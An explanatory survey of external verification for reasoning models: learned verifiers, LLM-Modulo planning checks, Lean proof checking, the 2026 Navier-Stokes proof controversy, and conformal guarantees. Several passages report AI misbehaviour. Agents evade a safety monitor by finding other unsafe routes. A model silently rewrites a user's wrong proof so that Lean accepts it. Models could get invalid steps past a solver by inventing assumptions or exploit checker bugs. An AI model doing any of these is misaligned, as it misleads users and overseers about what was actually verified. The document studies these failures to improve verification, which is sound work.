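A stronger guarantee would require the verifier to reject every faulty trace on most problems, whatever the trace's source. The number of training problems in the formula above is enough for this if each problem has only a few correct traces and the learner sees them all. The learner can then treat any departure from those traces as an error. In practice, the verifier would also reject correct traces missing from the supplied set.

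If a problem has many correct traces and the learner sees only one, it can still avoid accepting faulty traces by accepting a new trace only when every candidate verifier consistent with the training data accepts it. This works because the perfect verifier is one of those candidates. But for some sets $H$, any learner that is sound and accepts at least half of the correct traces needs a number of examples proportional to $|H|$ instead of its logarithm, which is impossible with $2^{1000}$ candidates. Other sets require fewer examples. If the only unknown is which of $n$ axioms a proof may use, the learner can accept just the axioms it has seen in correct proofs, and the number of examples it needs grows only in proportion to $n$.

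Balcan and colleagues allow a limited number of soundness mistakes (accepting a wrong step) and count them separately from completeness mistakes (rejecting a right one). Suppose exactly one of $n$ possible steps is invalid. A verifier that must never accept the invalid step may have to reject all $n-1$ valid steps before an expert clears them. A verifier that is allowed one soundness mistake can accept every step until the expert identifies the invalid one.

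They then pair a verifier with a weak generator. On a share $\gamma$ of problems, the generator must have a probability of at least $\alpha$ of proposing a correct next step whenever the steps so far are correct. The system samples candidates for each step until the verifier accepts one, and outputs "I don't know" if none passes. With $\alpha = 0.2$ and 20 steps, the generator alone might produce a correct trace only once in $10^{14}$ attempts. With 39 tries per step, the generator has a better than 99% chance of proposing a correct candidate at every step.

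Let $M_s$ and $M_c$ be the largest numbers of soundness and completeness mistakes that the verifier can make while it learns. After enough training problems, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the finished system satisfies

$$P(\text{wrong trace}) \le \varepsilon_s = \frac{\varepsilon M_s}{M_s + M_c}, \qquad P(\text{"I don't know"}) \le (1-\gamma) + \varepsilon_c + \varepsilon_s + \delta$$

where $\varepsilon_c = \varepsilon M_c/(M_s+M_c)$. For example, take $\varepsilon = 10\%$, $\gamma = 90\%$, $\delta = 1\%$, one possible soundness mistake and 99 completeness mistakes. The system then outputs a wrong trace on at most 0.1% of problems and abstains on at most 21%. It answers at least 79%, so at most about 0.13% of its answers are wrong. The bound applies to the generator and verifier together, which avoids the problem of the checker whose accepted answers were only 33% right.

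The generator may react to the verifier's feedback, but new problems must come from the same distribution as before, and the guarantee does not carry over to a different generator. The verifier also has to train on its own interactions with the generator, because recordings of the generator working with a perfect verifier can omit what happens after the verifier makes a mistake. Balcan and colleagues construct a generator that often proposes a particular wrong step after the verifier has rejected a right one. A perfect verifier never rejects a right step, so that wrong step rarely appears in the recordings.

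The expert's labels also define what counts as correct. If the expert consistently misses a certain kind of error, a verifier can learn to accept such errors and still satisfy the theorem's guarantee.

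## Sound external checkers for plans, logic and proofs

A learned checker sometimes accepts wrong answers, and how often depends on which answers the model sends it. For some problems, an ordinary program can check answers and never accept a wrong one. A system that releases only the answers such a program accepts can guarantee that they are correct, which a reasoning model alone cannot do.

### The loop and its guarantee

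Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University calls this arrangement LLM-Modulo. The model proposes an answer and a sound checker tests it. If the answer passes, the system returns it. Otherwise the checker sends back an error message, such as "move 3 is illegal because block B has another block on top", and the model tries again. If the model runs out of attempts, the system returns nothing.

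The guarantee takes two lines to prove:

1. The system returns an answer only if the checker accepts it.
2. The checker is sound, so every answer it accepts meets the specification, and therefore every returned answer does.

The proof doesn't depend on the model, so it would hold even for one that output random letters. That system would almost never return an answer, though any answer it did return would be correct. How often the system returns an answer depends on the model. If each attempt is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, and the checker is also complete, the system returns an answer within $k$ attempts with probability $1-(1-p)^k$. For $p = 0.1$ and ten attempts, this is about 65%. For $p = 0$, it is zero for any $k$.

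Classical planning suits this loop well. A planning problem specifies a starting state, a goal, and a list of actions, each with the conditions it requires and the effects it produces. To check a plan, a program goes through the actions in order, confirms that each one's conditions hold, applies its effects, and tests whether the goal holds at the end. This check is sound and complete, and it takes time proportional to the plan's length, whereas finding a plan can take far longer.

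### OpenAI's o1 on planning problems

*Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. o1-preview found correct plans for 97.8% of 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, compared with 62.6% for the best earlier chat model. When the researchers replaced the names of the actions and objects with random strings, which leaves the logic of the problems unchanged, o1-preview's score fell to 37.3%. On 110 larger problems with ordinary names, each needing at least 20 moves, it scored 23.6%.

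Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved all the problems in the 600-problem sets in about 0.12 seconds each on a personal computer. The o1-preview runs took 40 seconds or more on average and cost about $42 per hundred problems. A reasoning model is therefore a slower and less reliable substitute for a planner when the problem is already written in the planner's formal language. A model is more useful when the problem is written in ordinary language, or when a checker exists but no good planner does.

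The researchers then put o1-preview in a loop with sound checkers on their five hardest problem sets. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a grid, and a bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The travel and trip problems require itineraries that satisfy a list of constraints. The table also shows what the formula above would predict if every attempt on every problem in a set had the same chance of success as the first.

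| Problem set | Alone | With checker | Rounds | Formula's prediction | Cost alone | Cost with checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 20 or more moves | 23.6% | 98.2% | 7 | 85% | $52 | $139 |
| Sokoban | 12.7% | 43.6% | 7 | 61% | $43 | $203 |
| Graph colouring, 20 points | 64% | 94% | 10 | over 99.9% | $27 | $56 |
| Travel planning | 10% | 65% | 10 | 65% | $68 | $432 |
| Trip planning, 10 cities | 4% | 15.5% | 4 | 15% | $131 | $535 |

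In Blocksworld the loop did better than the prediction, which suggests that o1-preview used the checker's feedback. GPT-4 had gained little from detailed feedback in earlier experiments by Stechly and colleagues. In Sokoban and graph colouring the loop did worse than the prediction, probably because the model kept failing on the same problems.

The loop cost two to six times as much but solved more problems. The cost per solved problem fell from about $2.00 to $1.29 in Blocksworld and rose from about $6.10 to $8.50 in Sokoban. A cheaper model with a checker can also outperform a more expensive model without one. On calendar scheduling, GPT-4o-mini, a small chat model, solved 97% of the problems for $2.48 with up to 50 rounds of checking, while o1-mini alone solved 94% for $2.70.

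A plan checker can reject every false plan, but it can't verify a claim that no plan exists, because there is no plan to check. Valmeekam and colleagues made 100 Blocksworld problems impossible by adding a condition to the goal. o1-preview recognised 27 of them as unsolvable, wrote a full but necessarily wrong plan for 54, and gave an empty plan without explanation for the other 19. In the version with random names, it recognised only 16% of the unsolvable problems and also declared 11.5% of the solvable ones impossible. In small cases, an exhaustive search can settle whether a plan exists, since five blocks can form only 501 different arrangements of stacks.

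Models have improved a great deal since 2024, so these accuracy figures are out of date. The proof of the loop's guarantee still applies to newer models because it doesn't depend on any property of the model.

### Checking a plan before it is finished

If a model makes an illegal move early in a plan, everything it writes afterwards may be wasted. *interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) therefore checks the plan while the model is still reasoning. At regular intervals, a copy of the model reads the trace so far and lists the moves in it, and an ordinary program tests those moves. If a move breaks a rule, the system deletes the text written since the copy was made and has the model continue with the error message in its context. After five failed corrections, the system returns "No solution".

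With up to four attempts per problem, Qwen3-30B solved 97.9% of a set of maze problems this way, compared with 88.8% when the same checkers saw only its final answers. On a set of programming problems, it solved 76.5%, compared with 64.0%. The guarantee now depends on whether the copy lists the moves correctly, but Bhat and colleagues found errors in only 0.04% of the maze states it extracted.

They also tested the system on τ²-bench, where an agent solves customers' problems for a telephone company under a written policy. Without checks, Qwen3-30B succeeded on 32.2% of the tasks. Checkers based on the policy raised this to 42.1%, and further rules, which the researchers wrote after studying some of the agent's failures, raised it to 71.1%. The final version, which also used a small language model to list the actions each request seemed to need, reached 87.7%. That model is a learned checker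 and carries no guarantee. The added rules may also help less with requests unlike those the researchers studied.

One of the added rules corrected the policy itself. The policy allowed the agent to add at most 2 GB of data to a customer's plan, but the benchmark required exactly 2 GB. A sound checker for the policy as written would have accepted 1 GB.

Checking individual actions also doesn't ensure that an agent completes the whole task safely and correctly. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review, describes an experiment in which a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. The finding comes from a single study and needs replication.

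### Proof assistants and AI theorem provers

A plan checker handles one type of problem, but a proof assistant such as Lean can check a proof of any statement written in its formal language. For example, a user might define a number as even if it equals $k + k$ for some whole number $k$, and claim that the sum of two even numbers is even. Given $a = k + k$ and $b = m + m$, the proof uses the number $k + m$ and shows that $a + b = (k+m) + (k+m)$.

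A mathematician, a search program or a language model can write the proof. Lean then turns it into a long series of elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel checks each step against a fixed set of rules. A bug in the search program may prevent it from finding a proof but can't make the kernel accept an invalid one. The user therefore has to trust only the kernel and the computer it runs on, instead of millions of lines of software or billions of network weights.

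A Lean file can compile without containing a complete proof, because Lean lets users write "sorry" in place of a missing argument. It also lets them add their own axioms. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) therefore requires a second check. After the kernel accepts a proof, a Lean command lists every axiom the proof depends on, and the list may contain only Lean's three standard axioms and openly declared assumptions. Some of the paper's declared assumptions are that a language model has judged something correctly, such as whether a document supports a claim. Lean can show that a conclusion depends on such an assumption, but it can't test the assumption.

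In AI theorem provers, a model writes proofs and the kernel checks them. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (Chen, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes how quickly these systems have improved on miniF2F, a set of mathematics problems already stated in formal languages. GPT-f, an early system from OpenAI, proved 31% of them. Delta-Prover, from 2025, proved 95.9% by having a general-purpose model break each theorem into smaller ones and revise its failed attempts. Others, such as DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover, use models trained specially to write formal proofs.

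Users of a theorem prover can see which statements remain unproved, whereas they can't tell from an ordinary test score which answers are wrong. A proof establishes only the formal statement, which may not mean what its author intended.

### Self-proving models

A checker can often verify an answer without a complete formal proof. The self-proving models of Amit and colleagues output an answer, then evidence for a checker built for that one type of question. In some cases, the evidence consists of replies to random follow-up questions from the checker. One of their examples is the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 84 and 30, the model might output 6, with the multipliers −1 and 3 as evidence. The checker confirms that 6 divides both numbers and that $-1 \times 84 + 3 \times 30 = 6$. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide this sum, so no common divisor can be larger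 than 6.

The soundness error $s$ limits how often the checker accepts a wrong answer, whatever the question. The success rate $\beta$, the chance that the checker accepts the model's own answer, is an average over questions from some distribution. A user with an unusual question therefore can't know in advance whether the model will be able to prove its answer, but she will find out when it tries. If users start to ask harder questions, $\beta$ may fall while $s$ stays the same.

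A fall in $\beta$ still matters if $s$ is not zero, because accepted answers become less reliable when right answers are rare, as with learned checkers. The share of accepted answers that are wrong can be as high as $s/\beta$. For $s = 0.1\%$, this is about 0.11% at $\beta = 90\%$ but 10% at $\beta = 1\%$. Repeating the exchange with new random questions lowers $s$. The greatest common divisor check needs no repetition, because its arithmetic rules out accepting a wrong answer.

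Exchanges of this kind can in principle also cover claims that have no short proof. Adi Shamir showed in 1990 that such exchanges exist for every problem in a large class that includes classical planning, even for the claim that no plan exists. However, the system that has to convince the checker may need an impractical amount of computation.

### Checking a deduction with a solver

Reasoning in ordinary language rarely comes with a formal proof, but a program can translate its steps into logic and check them one at a time. *LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this with Z3, a solver that determines whether a set of formal statements can all be true together.

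One of their examples uses invented words, so that a model can't rely on what it already knows. Alex is a zumpus, every zumpus is a yumpus, and no yumpus is cold. The question is whether Alex is cold. Suppose the model has already established that Alex is a yumpus. LogicTrack divides the next step into three parts:

- **Context:** Alex is a yumpus, and no yumpus is cold.
- **Explanation:** nothing further. (This part is for unstated background knowledge, such as that a father is a parent.)
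- **Conclusion:** Alex is not cold.

A language model translates the context and the explanation into logic. The system then adds the opposite of the conclusion and gives the solver all three statements:

$$Y(a), \qquad \forall x\,(Y(x) \to \neg C(x)), \qquad C(a)$$

Here $a$ is Alex, $Y$ means "is a yumpus" and $C$ means "is cold". The second statement, applied to Alex, gives $\neg C(a)$, which contradicts the third. The three statements can't all be true, so the conclusion must hold whenever the context does, and the step passes.

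In the published example, a Qwen model had first wrongly argued that Alex can't be cold because zumpuses are dull. The solver would reject that inference, since the premises don't rule out a zumpus that is both dull and cold. But if the model had listed "dull things are never cold" as its explanation, the inference would have been logically valid. The solver tests only whether a conclusion follows, so a model can get almost any step accepted by inventing a suitable assumption. In LogicTrack, GPT-4o-mini translates the steps and judges whether the assumptions are acceptable, and it can make mistakes at both tasks.

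When a step fails, the reasoning model receives the error and rewrites the step. If the step keeps failing, LogicTrack continues with the best attempt so far, so a final answer may rest on steps that never passed the solver's check. Hu and colleagues tested seven models on eight sets of reasoning questions. Average accuracy rose by 0.2 to 7.8 percentage points, depending on the model. The share of questions with a right answer and every step verified rose by 8 to 25 points. GPT-4o-mini improved the most on both measures, with accuracy rising from 70.7% to 78.5% and fully verified right answers from 21.5% to 46.6%. If LogicTrack had returned only fully verified answers, GPT-4o-mini would still have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

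The solver can also supply the reward during training. Chen and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on logic problems. They first asked it for complete Lean proofs, but it produced both a correct answer and a proof that Lean accepted on only 13.8% of the hard problems. In their method, PRoSFI, the model instead writes each step as a short record of the statements it uses, the rule it applies and the conclusion it draws, and a formal prover checks each step. A correct answer earns the full reward if every step passes and 0.3 of it otherwise.

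They compared this with training that rewarded only right answers. On the hard problems, final accuracy was almost the same, at 93.0% with the step checks and 91.3% without. With the checks, 76.1% of responses had both a right answer and sound reasoning, compared with 22.0% without. Another language model judged the soundness, so these last two figures are estimates. The problems also came with premises already in formal language, so the model did not have to do the hardest part of the translation.

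Both experiments suggest that a solver improves the reasoning more than the answers. *Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a related pattern in chains of thought produced without a solver. Formal checks disproved 39.3% of the steps in chains that reached the right answer and 52.4% in chains that reached a wrong one. Some of the disproved steps may have been sound but badly translated. Either way, a system that required every step to pass the checks would reject many right answers.

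### Questions that have no checker

One objection to external checkers is that most questions people ask a model are not mazes or theorems, and no program can determine whether a summary is fair or a diagnosis is wise. Even when a suitable formal language exists, translating the question into it may be the hard part. On one benchmark that Dantas and colleagues review, only 24.8% to 34.2% of the models' translations of planning problems had the right meaning. The objection holds for complete answers to open-ended questions, which have no specification to check against.

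However, models can write new checkers. Bhat and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 turn the telephone company's policy into a formal specification in Lean, write a checker for each rule, and prove that the checker matched the specification. A person then only has to compare the specification with the policy, without reading the checker's code. With these checkers, the agent succeeded on 83.8% of tasks, close to the 87.7% it achieved with checkers that people had validated. The method works for precise rules, such as a requirement that refunds go to the original payment method, but less well for vague ones. On a safety benchmark, one rule forbade the agent to use tools before it had "the necessary information", and the resulting checkers sometimes blocked legitimate actions.

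More generally, many answers have parts that a program can check. *VeryTrace*, by Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues (2026), translates a reasoning trace into a simple programming language. Ordinary software then redoes the calculations, checks that each step uses only earlier results, and tests any constraint it can evaluate, such as a rule that a robot must never enter a blocked square. A language model judges the remaining inferences. A separate model call extracts the constraints from the question before the model is shown the trace, so it can't omit a constraint because the trace breaks it.

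VeryTrace raised the robot planning success rate of the reasoning version of Qwen3-Next-80B from 60.3% to 89.3%, while a method in which the model questions its own draft reached 70.0%. On the 2025 AIME, VeryTrace raised the score from 25 to 27 out of 30, too small a change to mean much. On questions about family relationships, which require little calculation, VeryTrace scored 70.0% and the self-questioning method 70.3%. These results fit the idea that mechanical checks help most on tasks whose steps can be checked mechanically. VeryTrace still doesn't guarantee a correct answer, because after five failed rounds it returns its last answer anyway.

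Koomullil proposes returning only the part of an answer that passes the check. Suppose a system recommends a drug and supports the recommendation with several claims, including that the patient's kidney function is within the approved range. If the drug's label contradicts that claim, the system should remove it and record why, instead of reporting that 95% of the evidence is favourable. But the removed claim may be the one that decides whether the patient can safely take the drug, so anyone who acts on the shortened answer needs to see what is missing.

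The value of a partial check depends on which kinds of errors the model makes. If 8% of a model's contract summaries contain wrong arithmetic and a separate 12% misread a clause, a perfect arithmetic checker still leaves at least 12% of them wrong. Checks on actions are limited in the same way. In a test with file operations, Koomullil's Lean-verified checks blocked 67% of the unsafe actions he injected, compared with 28% for a simple list of forbidden commands. The remaining third got through because his conditions did not cover them.

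## What a machine-checked proof does not establish

When Lean accepts a proof from a language model, it has checked only that the formal statement, written in Lean's language, follows from Lean's axioms. A reader may also want to conclude that the formal statement is true, that it means the same as the ordinary-language theorem it is supposed to express, and that the written argument published alongside the Lean code is correct.

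The other two claims depend on autoformalisation, in which an AI system translates ordinary mathematical text into a formal language. Suppose a model mistranslates "there are infinitely many odd numbers" by writing "prime" instead of "odd". The new statement is also true, so Lean would still accept a correct proof of it, but the proof would be of a different theorem.

### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

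On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the best-known open problems in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. The problem asks whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can develop a singularity, meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution. OpenAI's answer is that a singularity can develop, even in a fluid that starts at rest and moves under a smooth external force.

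According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company gave different versions of the problem to groups of AI agents running on an unreleased model. A group of about 10,000 agents found the solution 88 hours after the first agents started work. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then spent 17 hours producing and checking a Lean version of the proof.

Mathematicians generally believe the result, but few have learned much from it. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) quotes James Maynard of Oxford, who found it "very difficult to really extract any human understanding" from the 166-page manuscript. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thought the proof could advance the field after "some serious re-writing". Independent researchers were still checking the proof in mid-October, according to Deutschlandfunk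 Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein*.

### A wrong proof with a correct translation

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that Lean's approval says little about the written paper. They start with a much simpler theorem, which is true: if $p(x) = x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$, then $p(x) \ge 0$ whenever $x \ge -1$. They then give a bad proof of it, which claims that

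$$p(x) = (x-1)(x+1)^2$$

and that both factors are nonnegative for $x \ge -1$. Both claims are wrong. At $x = 0$ the right-hand side is $-1$, while $p(0) = 1$, and $x - 1$ is negative for every $x$ below 1. The correct factorisation is $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. The square is never negative, and $x+1$ is not negative when $x \ge -1$, so the theorem follows.

When a user gave GPT-6 Astra the bad proof and asked for the same argument in Lean, the model returned a proof based on the correct factorisation, and Lean accepted it. The theorem is true and the Lean proof is valid, but the argument the user submitted is still wrong. A user who saw only that Lean had accepted the proof could easily conclude that the original argument was correct.

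The usual procedure encourages a model to fix mistakes in a proof silently while translating it into Lean. The model revises its translation until Lean accepts it, and Lean checks only whether the translation proves the theorem, not whether it matches the original proof. If the original argument is wrong, a faithful translation can never pass, so the model has to change the argument.

A model can also change a correct argument when writing it in Lean. In another example, the user supplied a valid proof about symmetric matrices that began with a change of coordinates. The model's Lean proof left out that step and reached the result by a different but valid calculation.

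### Mismatches in the Navier–Stokes paper

Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between OpenAI's paper and its Lean code. One concerns Lemma 8.6 of the paper, which deals with an equation $N\varphi = F$. Here $F$ is a known smooth function on a torus (a square with opposite edges joined), $N$ measures the rate of change in a fixed direction, and $\varphi$ is the unknown. The lemma limits how large $\varphi$ and its derivatives can be. Write $\|G\|_{C^r}$ for the largest value that $G$ or any of its derivatives up to order $r$ reaches, ignoring signs. The two versions are

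$$\text{paper: } \|\varphi\|_{C^m} \le C_m \|F\|_{C^{m+4}}, \qquad \text{Lean: } \|\varphi\|_{C^m} \le K_m \|F\|_{C^{m+5}}$$

where $C_m$ and $K_m$ are constants that do not depend on $F$.

The numbers come from splitting $F$ into waves, each with a frequency $k$. If $F$ has $m+4$ bounded derivatives, the strength of its waves shrinks at least as fast as $|k|^{-(m+4)}$. Solving the equation can multiply a wave's strength by up to about $|k|$, and taking $m$ derivatives multiplies it by about $|k|^m$, so the result shrinks like $|k|^{-3}$. In two dimensions there are roughly $r$ waves with frequency near $r$, so their total behaves like the sum of $r \cdot r^{-3} = 1/r^2$, which is finite. The Lean proof starts with one more derivative and gets $|k|^{-4}$, which is faster decay than necessary.

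Lean's bound is therefore weaker. For a wave that repeats 100 times across the square, each derivative is about 628 ($2\pi \times 100$) times as large as the one before, so Lean's limit on $\varphi$ is about 628 times as loose as the paper's, ignoring constants.

By this count four derivatives are enough, so the mismatch is no reason to think the printed lemma is false. But Lean has not checked the lemma as printed, and Bastounis and colleagues state that they make no claim about whether the written proof is correct.

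The paper and the Lean proof also bound a term involving pressure differently. To show that two solutions are identical, the paper bounds this term by a single measure of how much their velocities differ. The Lean proof uses a different method, and its bound also depends on how sharply the velocity difference varies from place to place. The two bounds are hard to compare.

Deutschlandfunk Nova reports that the team noticed the discrepancy only after two weeks of detailed checking, and that OpenAI has confirmed it. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. If so, Lean has checked only one, and people still have to check the other.

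AI systems may help with such comparisons. GPT-6 Astra described each mismatch in a little over three minutes, although the researchers had told it where to look.

### Trusting the theorem without the paper

A reader who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can ignore the paper. She needs to read the main statement in the Lean code and the definitions it uses, and check which axioms the proof depends on. If the statement means what she thinks it means, the theorem holds, even if the paper is badly written. Bastounis and colleagues accept this point, and Hindustan Times reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code accurately reflects a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem.

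People still have to confirm that the main Lean statement in OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, the public collection of Lean files, is equivalent to the intended one, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* notes. The statement is short compared with the proof. *NavierStokesAndEuler* describes it in one sentence: for every positive viscosity, there are smooth starting conditions and a smooth force for which no smooth solution with bounded energy lasts for all time. A companion theorem covers fluids whose motion repeats periodically in space.

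That comparison requires care because the theorem is that no solution exists. If the definition of a solution accidentally included a condition that no fluid could meet, the theorem would be trivially true, and Lean would accept a proof of it. A reviewer can test for this by proving in Lean that a fluid at rest, with no force on it, counts as a solution. Bastounis and colleagues report no such flaw in OpenAI's definitions.

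A Lean statement can also match the official problem exactly and still fail to express the question people wanted answered. Howlett (2026), in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, reports that OpenAI's proof seems eligible for the prize only through a "controversial loophole". Lean cannot settle a dispute about whether the official wording expresses that question.

The written argument matters more to people who want to use its methods. A mathematician who cites Lemma 8.6 with four derivatives relies on a claim that Lean has not checked. Kevin Buzzard, a Lean expert at Imperial College London, told a meeting at the Royal Society in October that the AI labs are doing only one part of the job.

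### Why no program can translate everything

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a limit on automatic translation. They imagine a textbook that lists polynomials $p_0, p_1, p_2, \ldots$ with whole-number coefficients in the variables $n$ and $x_1, \ldots, x_k$. The book uses one of them, $p_e$. For some natural numbers $n$, the equation $p_e = 0$ may have no solution in natural numbers $x_1, \ldots, x_k$. It defines $n_e$ as the smallest such $n$, sets $r_e = 1/(n_e + 1)$ and states that $(r_e + 1)^2 = r_e^2 + 2r_e + 1$.

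The algebra is easy, but the statement makes sense only if $n_e$ exists. It does not exist for the polynomial $x_1 + x_2 - n$, because $x_1 = n$ and $x_2 = 0$ always give a solution. A careless translation into Lean can hide this problem. Lean's function for the smallest number in a set returns 0 if the set is empty, so $n_e$ becomes 0 and $r_e$ becomes 1. Lean then accepts the equation, which reduces to 4 = 4.

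A faithful translator would have to determine whether $n_e$ exists, but no program can always do this for polynomials with at least nine unknowns $x_1, \ldots, x_k$. The proof uses the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program eventually stops. No program can solve it in general. For every program there is a polynomial $p_e$ such that $p_e = 0$ has a solution for a given $n$ exactly when the program stops on input $n$. So $n_e$ exists exactly when the program runs forever on some input.

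Even a device that could solve the halting problem would not be enough to determine whether a program stops on every input. Testing inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on with the device would eventually find an input on which the program runs forever, if there is one, but otherwise the search would never end. The theorem shows that no other way of using the device would work either. More complicated definitions make the problem harder without limit, which is why the researchers describe faithful translation as "harder than any computational problem".

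This result concerns the worst case. It applies to a translator that must give a correct verdict on every member of an infinite family of statements, though many members are easy, and one line was enough to deal with $x_1 + x_2 - n$. The theorem does not apply to a translator that may answer "I can't tell", just as a checker can be sound without being complete. A translator could also write "if $n_e$ exists, then the equation holds", which states the textbook's assumption without deciding whether it is true.

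A similar theorem shows that no program can determine for every other program whether it meets its specification, yet engineers prove particular programs correct. Likewise, the theorem about translation rules out a translator that is correct for every statement, but it does not predict how often translations of ordinary mathematics go wrong. Lean's default values for undefined operations are a more practical concern. Lean defines division by zero to give 0, for example, so a translation can silently include a case that the original text excluded.

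### How often translations go wrong

Measured error rates were negligible for the maze states in Bhat and colleagues' experiments but high for the planning problems in Dantas and colleagues' review. A maze state has a fixed format, while translating a planning problem or a theorem involves choosing definitions. Bastounis and colleagues document individual mismatches in the Navier–Stokes code, so their work does not give an error rate for research mathematics.

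The largest test they discuss seems to have gone badly. In spring 2026, Meta claimed to have translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, producing 45,000 verified declarations, such as definitions and theorems. Members of the Lean community then read parts of the result. Meta had counted 56% of the target statements in one book as formalised, but Jack McCarthy could not find one without a fatal error. Brian Nugent looked at the algebraic geometry files and concluded that the system had proved only what Lean's main library already contained. These comments come from an online discussion and do not measure the error rate for the whole collection. Meta had checked the translations for faithfulness, but mainly with other AI systems, which may have missed the same errors.

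How much people must check depends more on how many statements they want to rely on than on how long the proofs are. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines, but the theorem takes only one: if $n$ is greater than 2, no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$. A reader can check that line and the few definitions behind it, but a library of 45,000 declarations is much harder to check. Even if 99% of them were right, 450 would be wrong, and a mistake in one definition could spoil every theorem that uses it.

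Even when the formal statement is faithful, its proof must be trustworthy. If someone adds an axiom that contradicts the others, Lean will accept a proof of any statement, including $0 = 1$. Lean's list of the axioms behind a theorem would show the added axiom, but it would not reveal a bug in the kernel. *Human Peer Review over Proof Assistants* (2026), a blog essay, alleges that performance features in Lean 4 introduced several kernel bugs. The essay is a polemic against proof assistants, so its allegations need independent confirmation.

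A proof checker can have a bug that makes it accept an invalid proof. This risk may be greater with AI-written proofs, because a system that runs thousands of agents until Lean accepts something could find such a bug instead of a valid proof. Rerunning the proof through a second, independently written checker reduces the risk, because the same invalid proof would have to get past both.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

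In early October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. The release includes Lean formalisations, as Monitor.hr's *Napokon računalo koje* reports, but these do not cover all the results. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026), OpenAI warned that results without a formalisation could contain errors.

24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026) reports that errors affecting the results had already led to withdrawals and corrections of some manuscripts. It also cites an article by Melissa Lee. One of her senior colleagues tried to read a manuscript on a problem he found especially interesting, and said it was so hard to follow that he would have rejected it immediately as a journal referee.

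The number 722 therefore combines results with very different support. If a manuscript has a complete Lean proof of its main theorem, a reader can check the formal statement and trust the theorem, although the written argument may still be wrong. If it has no Lean proof, someone has to check the whole argument. A Lean proof of one lemma supports only that lemma and leaves the rest of the paper unchecked.

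Outsiders cannot yet run either kind of check on a later result. On 26 October, OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework that underlies much of modern physics, is mathematically well founded. Hindustan Times reports that the company is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee wants to be convinced the proof is correct before releasing it.

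### The same gap in software

Software specifications can also differ from what their authors intended. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (Cook, 2026) suggests using formal verification to prove, for instance, that a smart contract has a certain maximum liability. A smart contract is a program that holds money and pays it out automatically under set conditions.

Suppose an insurer wants to limit its total losses on such a contract to $10,000. A model translates this into the specification "no payment exceeds $10,000", writes the contract, and proves that it meets the specification. Five customers then make valid claims for $10,000 each, and the contract pays out $50,000. The proof was correct, but the specification limited each payment when the insurer had meant to limit the total.

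The insurer could have found the mistake by working through a case with two claims before anyone wrote a proof. A better specification would require that total payments never exceed $10,000. A contract that refuses every claim would meet that requirement too, so the specification also has to define when the contract must pay.

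## Guarantees stated as probabilities

A proof needs a formal specification, and a question such as "What is this journalist known for?" doesn't have one. People can still judge whether a model's past answers to such questions were right. Conformal prediction uses these judgments to give a probabilistic guarantee about future answers.

### What 99 labelled cases can guarantee

Suppose a developer has 99 questions with labelled answers, called calibration cases. She scores each case by how cautious the system would have had to be to avoid an error on it. She wants errors on at most 10% of new questions, so she sets the system's level of caution to the 90th smallest score. A new question's score is unknown because nobody has labelled its answer, but there is a 90% chance that the score is at or below this level, in which case the system is cautious enough to avoid an error.

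The proof assumes that the 99 calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that swapping any of them would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable. If no two scores are equal, the new score is then equally likely to have any rank among the 100. It is at or below the threshold exactly when it is one of the 90 smallest, which has probability 90/100.

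For $n$ calibration cases and an error target $\alpha$, the threshold $\hat q$ is the $k$-th smallest score, where $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$. The same argument gives

$$1-\alpha \;\le\; P(\text{new score} \le \hat q) = \frac{k}{n+1} \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}$$

With eight calibration cases and a 10% target, $k$ would be 9, but there is no ninth score, so the threshold is infinite and the system has to withhold every answer. A 10% target therefore needs at least nine calibration cases, and a 1% target needs at least 99.

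The proof does not depend on how the model works or how good the scores are. If the scores are poor, the guarantee still holds, but the threshold becomes so cautious that it removes most of the output. A model's own stated confidence has no such guarantee. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) found that the ranges models gave as 95% certain contained the true value far less than 95% of the time. More reasoning effort did not help on average, but a conformal correction brought most models close to 95%.

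### Removing claims until the rest is right

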